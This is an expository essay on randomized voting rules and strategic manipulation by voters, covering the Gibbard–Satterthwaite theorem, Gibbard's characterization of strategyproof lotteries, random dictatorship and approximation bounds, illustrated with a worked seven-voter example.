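# Randomization in voting: how chance affects manipulation and the quality of outcomes

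## What is manipulation in voting, and why can no deterministic rule prevent it?

Voting lets a group choose one option when its members disagree about which is best. In social choice theory, the field between economics and mathematics that studies such procedures, an election has a finite set of options, such as candidates, school sites or tax rates. Each voter ranks all the options from best to worst, without ties. The list of all the voters' rankings is the profile, and a voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a winner. Most rules in use are deterministic, so the same ballots always produce the same winner. A randomized rule uses the ballots to set each option's chance of winning and then draws the winner by lot.

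The main reason to consider drawing lots in an election is that under almost all deterministic rules, there are situations in which a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

### The standard rules and a seven-voter election

Six deterministic rules recur in this literature, and *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* (Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm) defines them all. Plurality elects the option that most voters rank first. With m options, Borda gives an option m − 1 points for every ballot that ranks it first, m − 2 for every ballot that ranks it second, and so on down to 0. Veto elects the option that the fewest voters rank last.

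Copeland and maximin compare options in two-way contests, where each voter backs the option they rank higher. An option's Copeland score is the number of contests it wins minus the number it loses. Its maximin score is the smallest number of voters who back it in any contest. Single transferable vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes in each round and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. The last remaining option wins.

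A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a two-way contest. There may be none. For example, if three voters rank the options a,b,c and b,c,a and c,a,b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Copeland and maximin rules always elect it. Rules that award points by position can fail to elect it, as Grossi (2021) points out in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. Single transferable vote can also fail to elect it.

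Now take seven voters and three options. Three voters rank a,b,c, three rank b,c,a, and one ranks c,b,a. Four of the seven prefer b to a and six prefer b to c, which makes b the Condorcet winner. Option a loses to b and also to c, each time by three votes to four. The Borda score of a is 3 × 2 = 6, that of b is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 10, and that of c is 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. The five rules that give scores come out like this:

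| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 3 | 1 | a, if the alphabet breaks ties |
| Borda | 6 | 10 | 5 | b |
| Veto (ballots not ranking it last) | 3 | 7 | 4 | b |
| Copeland | −2 | 2 | 0 | b |
| Maximin | 3 | 4 | 1 | b |

Single transferable vote eliminates c, transfers the seventh ballot to b, and elects b by four to three. Only plurality elects a, which loses to both other options head-to-head.

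The seventh voter's true ranking is c,b,a, so her worst option has won. If she puts b first instead, b wins with four first places to a's three. She gives up nothing, since c had no chance, and gets her second choice instead of her third. This is manipulation, which means reporting a false ranking to get an outcome one prefers. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain this way.

The same thing once happened on a larger scale in the Roman Senate. Grossi retells a debate on whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a dead consul. Pliny, who presided and favoured acquittal, demanded a three-way plurality vote because acquittal had slightly more first-choice support than either punishment. The senators who wanted execution voted for banishment, and banishment won.

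The definition assumes that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. This is reasonable for a committee and roughly reasonable for an election with good polls. Grossi defends the assumption in other cases by arguing that a designer cannot know how much a voter will find out and so should assume the worst.

### Why a useful lie is a problem

In the seven-voter election, the lie did no obvious harm, because it replaced a bad winner with the Condorcet winner. According to Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, some theorists, including Dowding and Hees, think democrats should not worry about manipulation at all.

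But a lie may not improve the outcome. A voting rule turns preferences into a decision, and its merit depends on receiving voters' true preferences. Shah, in *Voting II*, gives a small Borda election in which a lie does damage. Two voters rank b,a,c,d and a third ranks a,b,c,d. Honest ballots give b 8 points and a 7. If the third voter instead reports a,c,d,b, b falls to 6 points and a wins with 7, although two of the three voters rank b first. When critics raised this weakness with Borda in the eighteenth century, he replied that he meant his scheme only for honest men.

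Manipulation also harms the electorate as a whole. Conitzer and Walsh describe an option that most people like but nobody expects to do well. Its supporters vote for a likelier winner instead, so it loses, and the published count then hides its popularity from voters in the next election too. Well-informed voters also cast more effective ballots than badly informed ones, and people spend effort outguessing one another that could have gone into the question itself. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, adds that sincere voters feel regret when they learn afterwards that a false ballot would have served them better, and may lose trust in the procedure.

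Voters can also manipulate an election by planting false beliefs that change how others vote. Blin and Satterthwaite (1977) showed why this is possible in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, which proved that under every nondictatorial procedure, a voter's choice of ballot must sometimes depend on beliefs about the other voters.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

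Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, independently in 1975, proved that a strategyproof deterministic rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every combination of rankings, always returns exactly one winner, and has at least three possible winners. An option is a possible winner if it wins under at least one profile. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, whatever the others do.

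The proof for two voters is short. This version follows Shah, with the preliminary steps from Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. It starts with a strategyproof rule under which every option can win.

First, if x wins, it still wins after any ballot changes that don't move another candidate from below x to above it. Suppose one voter made such a change, from ballot P to ballot Q, and the winner switched from x to y. If P ranks y above x, a voter whose true ranking is P gains by submitting Q. If P ranks x above y, then so does Q, because no candidate moved above x, and a voter whose true ranking is Q gains by submitting P. In both cases a voter can gain by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

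Second, if both voters rank x above y, then y cannot win. Suppose y did win. If we move x to the top of both ballots, this moves nothing above y, so y still wins. But x wins under some profile, and we can get from that profile to any profile with x on top of both ballots without moving anything above x. So x must win, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose voter 1 ranks a first and b second, and voter 2 ranks b first and a second. Both voters rank all other options below b, so the winner is a or b. Suppose it is a. If voter 2 moves a to the bottom, the winner is still a or b. It cannot be b, because then voter 2 could have gained by submitting this ballot in the original case. So a wins even when voter 2 ranks it last, and by the first step a wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, which means voter 1 controls a. If b had won originally, the same reasoning would have given voter 2 control of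 b.

So for any two options x and y, either voter 1 controls x or voter 2 controls y. If voter 1 controls nothing, voter 2 controls everything and is the dictator. Otherwise voter 1 controls some option a. For any other option c and a third option d, either voter 1 controls c or voter 2 controls d. Voter 2 cannot control d, because if voter 1 ranked a first and voter 2 ranked d first, both options would have to win. So voter 1 controls c. Since c could be any option other than a, voter 1 controls every option and is the dictator.

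For larger electorates, Demuynck uses induction. Requiring two of the voters to cast identical ballots gives a strategyproof rule with one voter fewer, which must have a dictator, and some further work shows that the original rule has one too. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a proof that may be easier to picture. A group is decisive if its members can elect any option by all ranking it first. The whole electorate is decisive, and Ninjbat shows that every decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leads to a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

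### What each condition does

The proof uses the third option exactly once, to find d. With only two options that step fails, and so does the theorem. Under majority rule between two options, a false ballot is a vote for the one you like less, so it can't help you. The theorem applies only when at least three options can win. A rule that takes a majority vote between a and b and ignores everything else is therefore strategyproof even with twenty options on the ballot, though most people would object to it for ignoring the other eighteen.

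The theorem also assumes that voters can hold any ranking. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and every voter likes options less the further they lie from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, a rule can then order the voters by favourite and elect the middle voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of the winner, which moves the winner further away. So the rule is strategyproof, and Conitzer and Walsh note that it always elects the Condorcet winner. The seven-voter election is single-peaked on the line a, b, c, and its middle favourite is b. But nobody can make voters have such preferences, and Conitzer and Walsh observe that a rule that rejects all other ballots as invalid just forces some people to lie.

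The third condition is that the rule picks a single winner. A rule that can declare a tie can escape the theorem under some assumptions about how voters compare sets of options. But in most elections someone must eventually take office, and any fixed method of choosing from the tied set produces a single-winner rule, to which the theorem applies again. Changing the form of the ballot does not help either, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers games in which the players' moves do not have to be rankings.

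The theorem guarantees only that a manipulable profile exists. It doesn't show how often such profiles arise, so Durand's paper compares rules by how often they can be manipulated.

### Bringing in chance

The remaining condition is that the rule be deterministic. Gibbard had argued that asking whether a rule with ties is manipulable makes no sense until we know how the ties are broken, and that breaking them by lot turns the outcome into a set of probabilities. He took up that case in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). A randomized rule, which he calls a decision scheme, assigns to each profile a lottery, which gives every option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. A deterministic rule is the special case in which every lottery gives some option probability one.

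Under a randomized rule, whether a voter gains from lying depends on how they compare lotteries, which their ranking of the options doesn't determine. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who ranks a, b, c and must choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. If the voter's utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, b is worth 2 and the gamble 1.5, so the voter prefers b. If the utilities are 3, 1 and 0, b is worth 1 and the gamble is still worth 1.5, so the voter prefers the gamble, though the honest ballot is the same in both cases.

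Utilities fit a ranking if they give x a higher number than y exactly when the ranking puts x above y. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over all options, of the option's utility times its probability. Under Gibbard's definition, a randomized rule is strategyproof if, for every voter, every profile and every set of utilities that fits the voter's true ranking, no false ranking yields a lottery with higher expected utility than the true one does. The definition covers all such utilities because the designer sees only rankings and cannot tell which utilities lie behind them. If the guarantee held for only some utilities, the designer could not be sure that every ballot was honest. Conitzer and Walsh rightly call the definition quite conservative, since a weaker one would admit more rules.

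There is an equivalent test that needs no utilities. Suppose a voter ranks the options x₁, x₂, …, xₘ from best to worst, and let qₖ be the probability that one of the top k wins. Then

expected utility = U(xₘ) + [U(x₁) − U(x₂)]·q₁ + [U(x₂) − U(x₃)]·q₂ + … + [U(xₘ₋₁) − U(xₘ)]·qₘ₋₁.

Every bracket is positive, and a suitable choice of utilities can make any one of them arbitrarily large relative to the others. So a rule is strategyproof exactly when no lie can raise any of the qₖ.

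Plurality is still not strategyproof if a fair coin breaks ties. In the seven-voter election, a and b each win with probability one half when all ballots are honest. If the seventh voter, who ranks c,b,a, puts b first instead, her chance of getting one of her top two candidates rises from one half to one, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

Chance can do more when it enters the rule at an earlier stage, and researchers have used it in three ways. One is to remove the incentive to lie altogether. If the organisers draw a single ballot at random and elect its first choice, no voter has a reason to lie. However, Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that only a narrow family of randomized rules is strategyproof.

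Randomization can also help when voters are honest, because rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If the three voters who put a first in the seven-voter election would find b disastrous, while the other four barely care who wins, then a may be best for the group, and no rule that uses only rankings can detect this. A lottery can hedge by giving a some chance of winning. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies the loss that comes from relying on rankings, and defines a voting rule as a map from rankings to probabilities.

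The last use of randomness leaves profitable lies possible but tries to make them hard to find. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm add a preliminary round of two-way contests to an ordinary voting rule and draw the pairings at random after the votes are in, so a manipulator has to account for every possible draw.

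## How does drawing lots remove the reason to lie?

Under random ballot, the simplest randomized rule, the organisers draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, called this the random dictator system because the voter whose ballot is drawn decides the election alone.

If the organisers draw your ballot, its first choice wins, so you do best by putting your true favourite first. If they draw someone else's, yours has no effect. Nothing you write changes the odds of the draw, so you have no reason to lie. Votes for unpopular candidates aren't wasted either, because every ballot has the same chance of being drawn.

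In the seven-voter election, with three ballots a,b,c, three b,c,a and one c,b,a, random ballot elects a with probability 3/7, b with probability 3/7 and c with probability 1/7.

Gibbard describes a second rule, the random-pair rule. The organisers collect the ballots, draw two options at random, and choose between them by majority, tossing a coin if they tie. The seven-voter election has three possible pairs. Option b beats both a and c, and c beats a, so b wins with probability 2/3, c with 1/3, and a never. Your ballot counts only for which of the two drawn options you rank higher, so ranking them falsely can only swing the result to the one you like less.

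A third rule elects each option with a probability proportional to its Borda score. With three options, each voter puts two slips in the drum for their first choice and one for their second, and the organisers draw one slip to pick the winner. The seven-voter election produces 21 slips, with 6 for a, 10 for b and 5 for c. Every voter has the same two slips and one slip to hand out, and does best by giving the two to their favourite and the one to their second choice.

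### Checking the seventh voter

The seventh voter gained by lying under plurality, so she is the natural one to test. For each of her six possible ballots, the table lists the chances that a, b and c win, in that order, when the other six voters are honest.

| Her ballot | Random ballot | Random pair | Borda-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| c,b,a (true) | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 6/21, 10/21, 5/21 |
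| c,a,b | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/21, 9/21, 5/21 |
| b,c,a | 3/7, 4/7, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 6/21, 11/21, 4/21 |
| b,a,c | 3/7, 4/7, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 7/21, 11/21, 3/21 |
| a,b,c | 4/7, 3/7, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 8/21, 10/21, 3/21 |
| a,c,b | 4/7, 3/7, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 8/21, 9/21, 4/21 |

A false ballot can benefit her under some utilities only if it raises the chance of c, her favourite, or lowers the chance of a, her last choice. Under random ballot, no false ballot does either. Putting b first, the lie that helped her under plurality, lowers c's chance by 1/7 and leaves a's chance unchanged.

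By contrast, Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of randomized voting, notes that plurality, Copeland and Borda remain manipulable in a very strong sense when lots are used only to break ties. Under such rules, a voter can sometimes lie and get a lottery in which they prefer every possible winner to every possible winner under honest voting.

### Gibbard's theorem

We can combine these rules without losing strategyproofness. Gibbard's example is to toss a coin and use random ballot if it lands heads and random pair if it lands tails. A voter who can't gain by lying under either rule can't gain by lying when a coin decides between them. Gibbard's 1977 theorem rules out the more attractive methods he said one might have hoped for, such as picking the best options in a reasonable way and leaving only the final choice among them to chance.

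The theorem uses two kinds of rule. Under a unilateral rule, the outcome depends on one fixed voter only. Under a duple rule, only two fixed options can ever win. Every strategyproof randomized rule d is a probability mixture of rules of these kinds, so that for every option x and profile P,

d(x, P) = α₁d₁(x, P) + α₂d₂(x, P) + … + αₖdₖ(x, P),

where the weights are positive, add up to one and do not depend on the ballots, and each dᵢ is unilateral or duple.

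Random ballot mixes seven unilateral rules, one dictatorship per voter, with weight 1/7 each. Random pair mixes three duple rules with weight 1/3 each. The Borda-proportional rule can be written as either kind of mixture. The organisers could draw a voter and elect that voter's first choice with probability 2/3 and second choice with probability 1/3, or they could draw a pair of options and a voter, and elect whichever of the two that voter prefers. Both procedures elect the three options with probabilities 6/21, 10/21 and 5/21.

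The proof starts with one voter swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot, so that y moves from just below x to just above it. If the swap raised the combined chance of winning for the options ranked above both, a voter who valued those options at nearly 1 and all others at nearly 0 would gain by swapping. If the swap lowered it, a voter with such utilities who truly ranked y above x would gain by reporting x above y. Under a rule where no voter can gain by lying, the combined chance therefore stays the same. The same argument applies to any group made up of the top options on the ballot, as long as it contains both x and y or neither, so the swap can change only the chances of x and y.

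The probability can also move only toward the candidate the voter raises. If raising y above x lowered y's chance, x would gain exactly what y lost, and a voter who truly prefers x would benefit from ranking it below y. In the table, when the seventh voter changes c,b,a to b,c,a, the Borda-proportional rule moves 1/21 of the probability from c to b and leaves a's chance unchanged.

Gibbard shows that these two conditions are also enough to remove the reason to lie. A voter can turn a true ranking into any false one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring options, each time lifting one above another that the voter really prefers. Each swap either shifts probability from the preferred option to the other or changes nothing, so the voter can't end up better off.

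The second stage concerns how much probability a swap moves. Say voter k swaps x and y, and another voter j changes the order of a different pair. That pair leaves out at least one of x and y. If it leaves out y, j's change doesn't affect y's chance, either before or after k's swap. So k's swap adds the same amount to y's chance whether or not j makes the change. If the pair leaves out x, the same reasoning applies to what x loses, which equals what y gains. The size of the shift can therefore depend only on k's own ranking and on which other voters prefer x to y. Gibbard then shows that these two influences add.

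That lets him split the rule into parts. For each voter, he finds the smallest amount of probability that each swap can shift, whatever the other voters do. These minimum effects form a unilateral rule for that voter. After he subtracts them, the effect of swapping x and y depends only on how the voters compare x with y. The remainder therefore splits into duple rules, one for each pair of options. An option may also have a fixed chance of winning even when everybody ranks it last. This chance doesn't depend on any ballot, so it counts as unilateral.

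Under the Borda-proportional rule, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot shifts a probability of exactly 1/21 between them, whatever the other voters do, so the rule is made up entirely of unilateral parts. Under random pair, a swap shifts 1/3 if it changes the majority between the two options and nothing otherwise. The smallest shift is zero, so the rule is entirely duple.

### Why some mixtures still reward lying

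The theorem in this form gives only a necessary condition, so a unilateral or duple rule can still reward lying. A rule that elects voter 1's last choice is unilateral, but voter 1 gains by lying. A rule that elects whichever of a and b has fewer supporters is duple, but it rewards supporters of a for backing b. A duple rule can also reward lying if the result depends on comparisons other than a against b. Suppose a and b are the only possible winners, and a wins if most voters put c first. A voter who ranks a first, c second and b third may then gain by putting c first.

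In the exact version of Gibbard's theorem, a randomized rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules that each satisfy the two swap conditions.

In 1979, Salvador Barberà gave a more concrete description of the strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike (anonymous rules) and all options alike (neutral rules). *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) restates his result that every such rule is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule.

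A point-voting rule gives an option a fixed amount of probability for each voter who ranks it first, the same or a smaller amount for each voter who ranks it second, and so on down the ballot. With n voters, the amounts from one ballot add up to 1/n. Random ballot is the point-voting rule that gives the full 1/n to each voter's first choice.

A supporting-size rule compares options pair by pair and divides a total probability of 2/(m(m − 1)) between the two options in each pair. Option x's share against y depends only on how many voters prefer x to y, and never shrinks as that number grows. The random-pair rule gives the whole amount to the option with more supporters, while the Borda-proportional rule splits it in proportion to the number of supporters. In the seven-voter election, b has four supporters against a and six against c. Under the Borda-proportional rule, each supporter adds 1/21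 to b's probability, which gives 10/21 again. According to Brandt and colleagues, several later authors reinvented both rules, apparently without knowing of Barberà's work.

### The random dictatorship theorem

Ex post efficiency requires that a rule never elect an option when every voter prefers the same other option to it. Adding this condition eliminates most of the family. In the third row of the table, for example, the seventh voter casts the ballot b,c,a, so all seven ballots rank b above c. Random pair still elects c a third of the time, when it draws c and a, and the Borda-proportional rule elects c with probability 4/21. Random ballot never elects c, because no voter ranks it first.

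With three or more options, every rule that is both strategyproof and ex post efficient is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and elects that voter's first choice. Gibbard credits this general result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

If the voting rule is efficient, the mixture in the main theorem can't contain a duple rule. A duple rule for x and y always elects one of them, even when everybody ranks some third option z above both. Efficiency requires x and y to have no chance in that case. So only unilateral rules remain.

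Suppose a part of the mixture depends only on voter k, who ranks x above y. If all the other voters also ranked x above y, efficiency would give y no chance of winning. Since this part doesn't depend on the other voters' ballots, it gives y no chance however they vote. The same argument rules out every option except k's first choice, so this part always elects that option. The proof needs a third option to serve as z. With only two options, majority rule is both strategyproof and efficient.

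Weakening the efficiency condition does not help much. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) point out in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that random dictatorships are still the only strategyproof rules if we require only that an option win for certain when every voter ranks it first.

Random ballot fails a stronger condition, which is that a rule never returns a lottery that all voters would trade for another. Suppose two voters rank the options a,b,c and c,b,a, and both value their favourite at 1, b at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Random ballot gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while electing b for certain would give both 0.9. Gibbard proves that any strategyproof rule with at least three options that meets this condition must be a dictatorship with a single fixed dictator.

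Using a lottery only to decide close elections is not enough to remove the reason to lie. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barberà (1977) proved that if a rule satisfies a unanimity condition and doesn't leave too much to chance, it is either dictatorial or manipulable, and uniformly so. The strategyproof rules above leave a great deal to chance. As Brandt notes, random ballot produces a certain winner only if all voters share a favourite, and the Borda-proportional rule never produces one when there are more than two options.

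### If voters report utilities

Aanund Hylland found in an unpublished 1980 paper that even if voters report how strongly they feel, by giving a utility for every option, a strategyproof rule that elects any option that everyone likes best must be a random dictatorship. Gibbard had already considered games with moves other than rankings in a 1978 sequel.

Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof based on near-ties in a voter's preferences. Suppose voter 1's favourite is a, and voter 2 values b at 1 and a at just under 1. Voter 2 could claim a as her favourite and get a for certain. An honest report must serve her at least as well, so almost all the probability must go to a and b. As the gap between her values for a and b shrinks to zero, their chances approach shares that add up to one. Dutta and colleagues show that these shares are the same whichever two options the voters like best.

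They then show that a third option can't win. Voter 1's share must be at least the chance of a plus the chance of all third options, or she could gain by lying. Voter 2's share must likewise be at least the chance of b plus the chance of all third options. The two shares add up to one, so the chance of a, the chance of b and twice the chance of the third options can total at most one. Those chances already total one with the third options counted once, so the third options have no chance of winning.

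The argument needs utilities that can be arbitrarily close together, so the result fails if voters can only report utilities on a grid. Dutta and colleagues construct a strategyproof rule for two voters and three options that gives some probability to a compromise option when both voters value it at half or more. On a grid with steps of size η, the compromise can get a probability of at most η/(1 + η), which is 1/9 when the steps are 1/8. As the steps shrink, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship, so a coarse grid allows only a small departure from one.

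### If voters may be indifferent

All the theorems about rankings so far assume that voters rank options without ties. This assumption is poor when, for example, a group assigns rooms to its members, because most people care only about which room they get themselves.

When voters can rank options as tied, Gibbard's description no longer covers every strategyproof rule. His example is serial dictatorship, in which a first voter narrows the options down to their favourites and a second voter chooses among those. Nobody can gain by lying, but the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, because the second voter's ballot matters only when the first voter has tied favourites. Gibbard takes little comfort from this exception, because a strategyproof rule must still coincide with such a mixture whenever no voter is indifferent.

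The usual extension of random ballot is random serial dictatorship. The organisers put the voters in a random order, and each voter in turn keeps only their favourites among the options that remain. This rule is strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it can waste probability. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters:

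- Voter 1 likes a and c equally, then b, then d.
- Voter 2 likes b and d equally, then a, then c.
- Voter 3 ranks a,d,b,c.
- Voter 4 ranks b,c,a,d.

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b 5/12 each, and c and d 1/12 each. Option c wins when voter 1 goes first and narrows the choice to a and c, and voter 4 goes next and picks c. All four voters would rather have an even chance of a or b, whatever their utilities. Voter 1, for example, has a one-half chance of a favourite under both lotteries, but d can win only under random serial dictatorship.

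Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no anonymous and neutral extension of random ballot can avoid such waste and remain strategyproof. This holds even under a much weaker kind of strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that would benefit the voter under every utility function that fits the voter's true ranking. Brandt reports a later theorem that does not require the rule to extend random ballot. Its proof was found by computer and verified by a proof-checking program.

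### Is random ballot a solution or another impossibility?

Gibbard called his own examples "unattractive" and considered any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. On his view, the 1977 theorem is one more impossibility result. Brandt finds it much more positive than the theorem about deterministic rules. A fixed dictator is unacceptable nearly everywhere, but random ballot gives every voter the same power, and economists use versions of it to assign objects to people fairly. Both accept the mathematics but differ on whether an equal chance before the draw makes up for a bad winner after it.

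One worry is that random ballot can elect fringe options. An option that one voter in a hundred loves and the other ninety-nine hate has a 1% chance of winning. In the seven-voter election, a has a 3/7 chance although it loses to each of the other options head-to-head. Random pair does better here, since an option that loses every head-to-head contest can never win.

Even with just two options, random ballot can satisfy fewer voters on average than majority rule. Brandt gives the example of three voters who split two to one. Majority rule satisfies two of the three for certain. Random ballot satisfies each of those two with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/9. But random ballot also gives the minority some chance of getting its way, which majority rule never does.

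Amar (1984) argued for electing legislatures by "lottery voting", in which one randomly drawn ballot decides each district. A candidate with 60 percent of the vote would have a 60 percent chance of the seat. In a legislature of 100 districts that all split 60 to 40, the smaller party would win about 40 seats on average, while majority rule would give it none. This seems to me the most convincing use of the rule, because the luck in single districts partly cancels out across the chamber, which can't happen in an election for a single president.

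Brandt also thinks the answer depends on the application. Choosing a political leader by lot would be controversial, but choosing a restaurant or the music for a party by lot seems natural, particularly if the group chooses often. Sometimes a group can also treat the probabilities as shares of time or money, so no draw is needed. Random ballot asks voters for very little information, and it always rewards turning out. If the seventh voter stays home, a and b each win with probability 1/2. If she votes, she gives c a 1/7 chance and cuts a's chance to 3/7. However, voters have to trust the draw as well as the count.

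I think the more serious objection is that random ballot ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, where each voter has a different favourite and all share the same second choice. That second choice would beat any other option by 999 votes to 1 in a head-to-head vote, but random ballot gives it no chance of winning.

The other strategyproof rules barely improve on this. Under random pair, a Condorcet winner wins exactly when the organisers draw it as one of the two options, which has probability 2/m when there are m options. For the 1,001 options, that is about 0.2 percent. The Borda-proportional rule also gives about 0.2 percent, and picking an option uniformly at random would give 0.1 percent.

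Brandt and colleagues prove that with m options and three or more voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of being chosen. The proof starts by averaging a given rule over all ways of renaming the voters and the options. This produces an anonymous and neutral rule with the same guarantee, so Barberà's description applies. A supporting-size rule can give an option a probability of at most 2/(m(m − 1)) for each of its m − 1 rivals, or 2/m in total.

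Under a point-voting rule, an option's chance of winning depends only on its own positions on the ballots. Brandt and colleagues construct a set of ballots in which at least half of the m options could each become the Condorcet winner if voters reordered only the other options. Each of these options must therefore already have at least the probability that the rule guarantees to a Condorcet winner. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the guarantee can't exceed 2/m. Random pair is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that reaches this bound.

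But a compromise isn't always worth protecting. Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969) describes a club of 101 members who must choose one entertainment. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. Football fans like the musical only slightly more than ballet, and ballet fans like it only slightly more than football. The musical is the Condorcet winner, yet a fifty-fifty lottery between football and ballet would beat it by 100 votes to 1. Random ballot comes very close to that lottery, giving football and ballet a 50/101 chance each and the musical 1/101. Rankings alone don't show whether the football and ballet fans dislike the musical this much or like it nearly as much as their favourite.

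Zeckhauser also considered letting members vote on lotteries as if they were ordinary options, which brings majority cycles back. Suppose the member who favors the musical prefers ballet to football. Then ballet beats the fifty-fifty lottery by 51 to 50, the musical beats ballet by 51 to 50, and the lottery beats the musical. The cycle disappears if people value the compromise enough. With one voter favoring each of three options, and utilities from 0 to 100, no lottery beats the compromise when the other two voters' utilities for it add up to more than 100.

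## If no voter may gain by lying, how closely can a randomized rule imitate the standard ones?

Under plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Each rule gives every option a score, so we can measure how far a winner's score falls short of the highest. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asked how close a strategyproof randomized rule can come to the highest score under each rule. Conitzer and Sandholm had suggested the idea in passing in 2006, when they noticed that the random-pair rule behaves rather like Copeland.

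A randomized rule has an approximation ratio of γ for a given score if, in every profile, the expected score of its winner is at least γ times the best score. The ratio therefore depends on the profile where the rule does worst. Suppose the organisers ignore the ballots and draw one of the m options uniformly at random. If all n voters share a favourite, that option has a plurality score of n and the others have 0, so the expected score is n/m and the ratio for plurality is 1/m.

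### Electing options in proportion to their scores

A positional scoring rule gives an option a₁ points for each ballot that ranks it first, a₂ for each that ranks it second, and so on down to aₘ for last, with no position worth more than the one above it. Procaccia's Rule 1 draws one voter at random and elects the option in position j on that ballot with probability aⱼ/(a₁ + … + aₘ), so each option wins with probability proportional to its total score. Rule 1 is one of Barberà's point-voting rules, so no voter gains by lying. With plurality points it is random ballot, and with Borda points it is the Borda-proportional rule.

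To find the guarantee, let B be the best score and T the total of all the scores. The best option wins with probability B/T and so contributes B²/T to the expected score. The other m − 1 options share T − B points. Their contribution is the sum of their squared scores divided by T, which is smallest when their scores are equal. If t = B/T is the best option's share of all points, then

ratio ≥ t + (1 − t)²/((m − 1)t).

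The best option often wins when t is large, and the other options are nearly as good when t is close to 1/m. The worst case is in between, at t = 1/√m, where the right-hand side equals 2/(√m + 1). With 100 options, that is 2/11, or about 0.18.

Under plurality scoring, the rule can do exactly this badly. Suppose 1,100 voters choose among 100 options, with 110 ranking a first and 10 ranking each of the other 99 options first. Random ballot elects a with probability 1/10, so its winner has an expected score of 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, which is 2/11 of a's 110.

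### Why no strategyproof rule does much better for plurality

Procaccia proves that the order 1/√m is the best possible for plurality. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. For any strategyproof rule with m = k² options and the same number of voters, the proof constructs votes that give the most first places to an option the rule is unlikely to elect.

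1. Suppose the rule has picked a duple part. Each duple part covers two options, so the options' chances of being covered add up to 2. The k options with the smallest chances therefore have a combined chance of at most 2k/k² = 2/k. Call them the neglected options.
2. Suppose instead that the rule has picked a unilateral part. The k voters whose ballots it is least likely to use have a combined chance of at most 1/k. Call them the neglected voters.
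3. Let each of the other k² − k voters put a different non-neglected option first. Their ballots settle what happens whenever the rule uses one of them. In that case at least one of the k neglected options, x, wins with probability at most 1/k.
4. Now let all k neglected voters put x first. Option x has k first places, and no other option has more than one.

If the rule picks a duple part, x wins with probability at most 2/k. If it picks a unilateral part, x wins with probability at most 1/k through the neglected voters plus 1/k through the rest, for a total of at most 2/k. The expected score of the winner is at most (2/k) × k + 1 = 3, while x's own score is k. So no strategyproof rule has a ratio above 3/√m. With 100 options, this upper bound is 0.30, and random ballot guarantees 0.18.

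### Yao's principle and the limit for Borda

Borda scores are much closer together than plurality scores. An option can earn at most n(m − 1) of the nm(m − 1)/2 points that n voters give out, a share of 2/m. With four or more options, this share is at most 1/√m, so the lower bound for Rule 1 is smallest at t = 2/m, where it equals m/(2(m − 1)). This value falls toward 1/2 as m grows and is about 0.505 with 100 options.

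Procaccia uses a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977 to show that no strategyproof rule can do much better. Shah explains it with a table in *CSC2556 Lecture 3 Voting III*. Each row is a unilateral or duple rule, each column is a profile, and each cell holds the fraction of the best score that the rule achieves on that profile. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof rule amounts to a lottery over the rows. Its ratio is its average in the column where that average is lowest.

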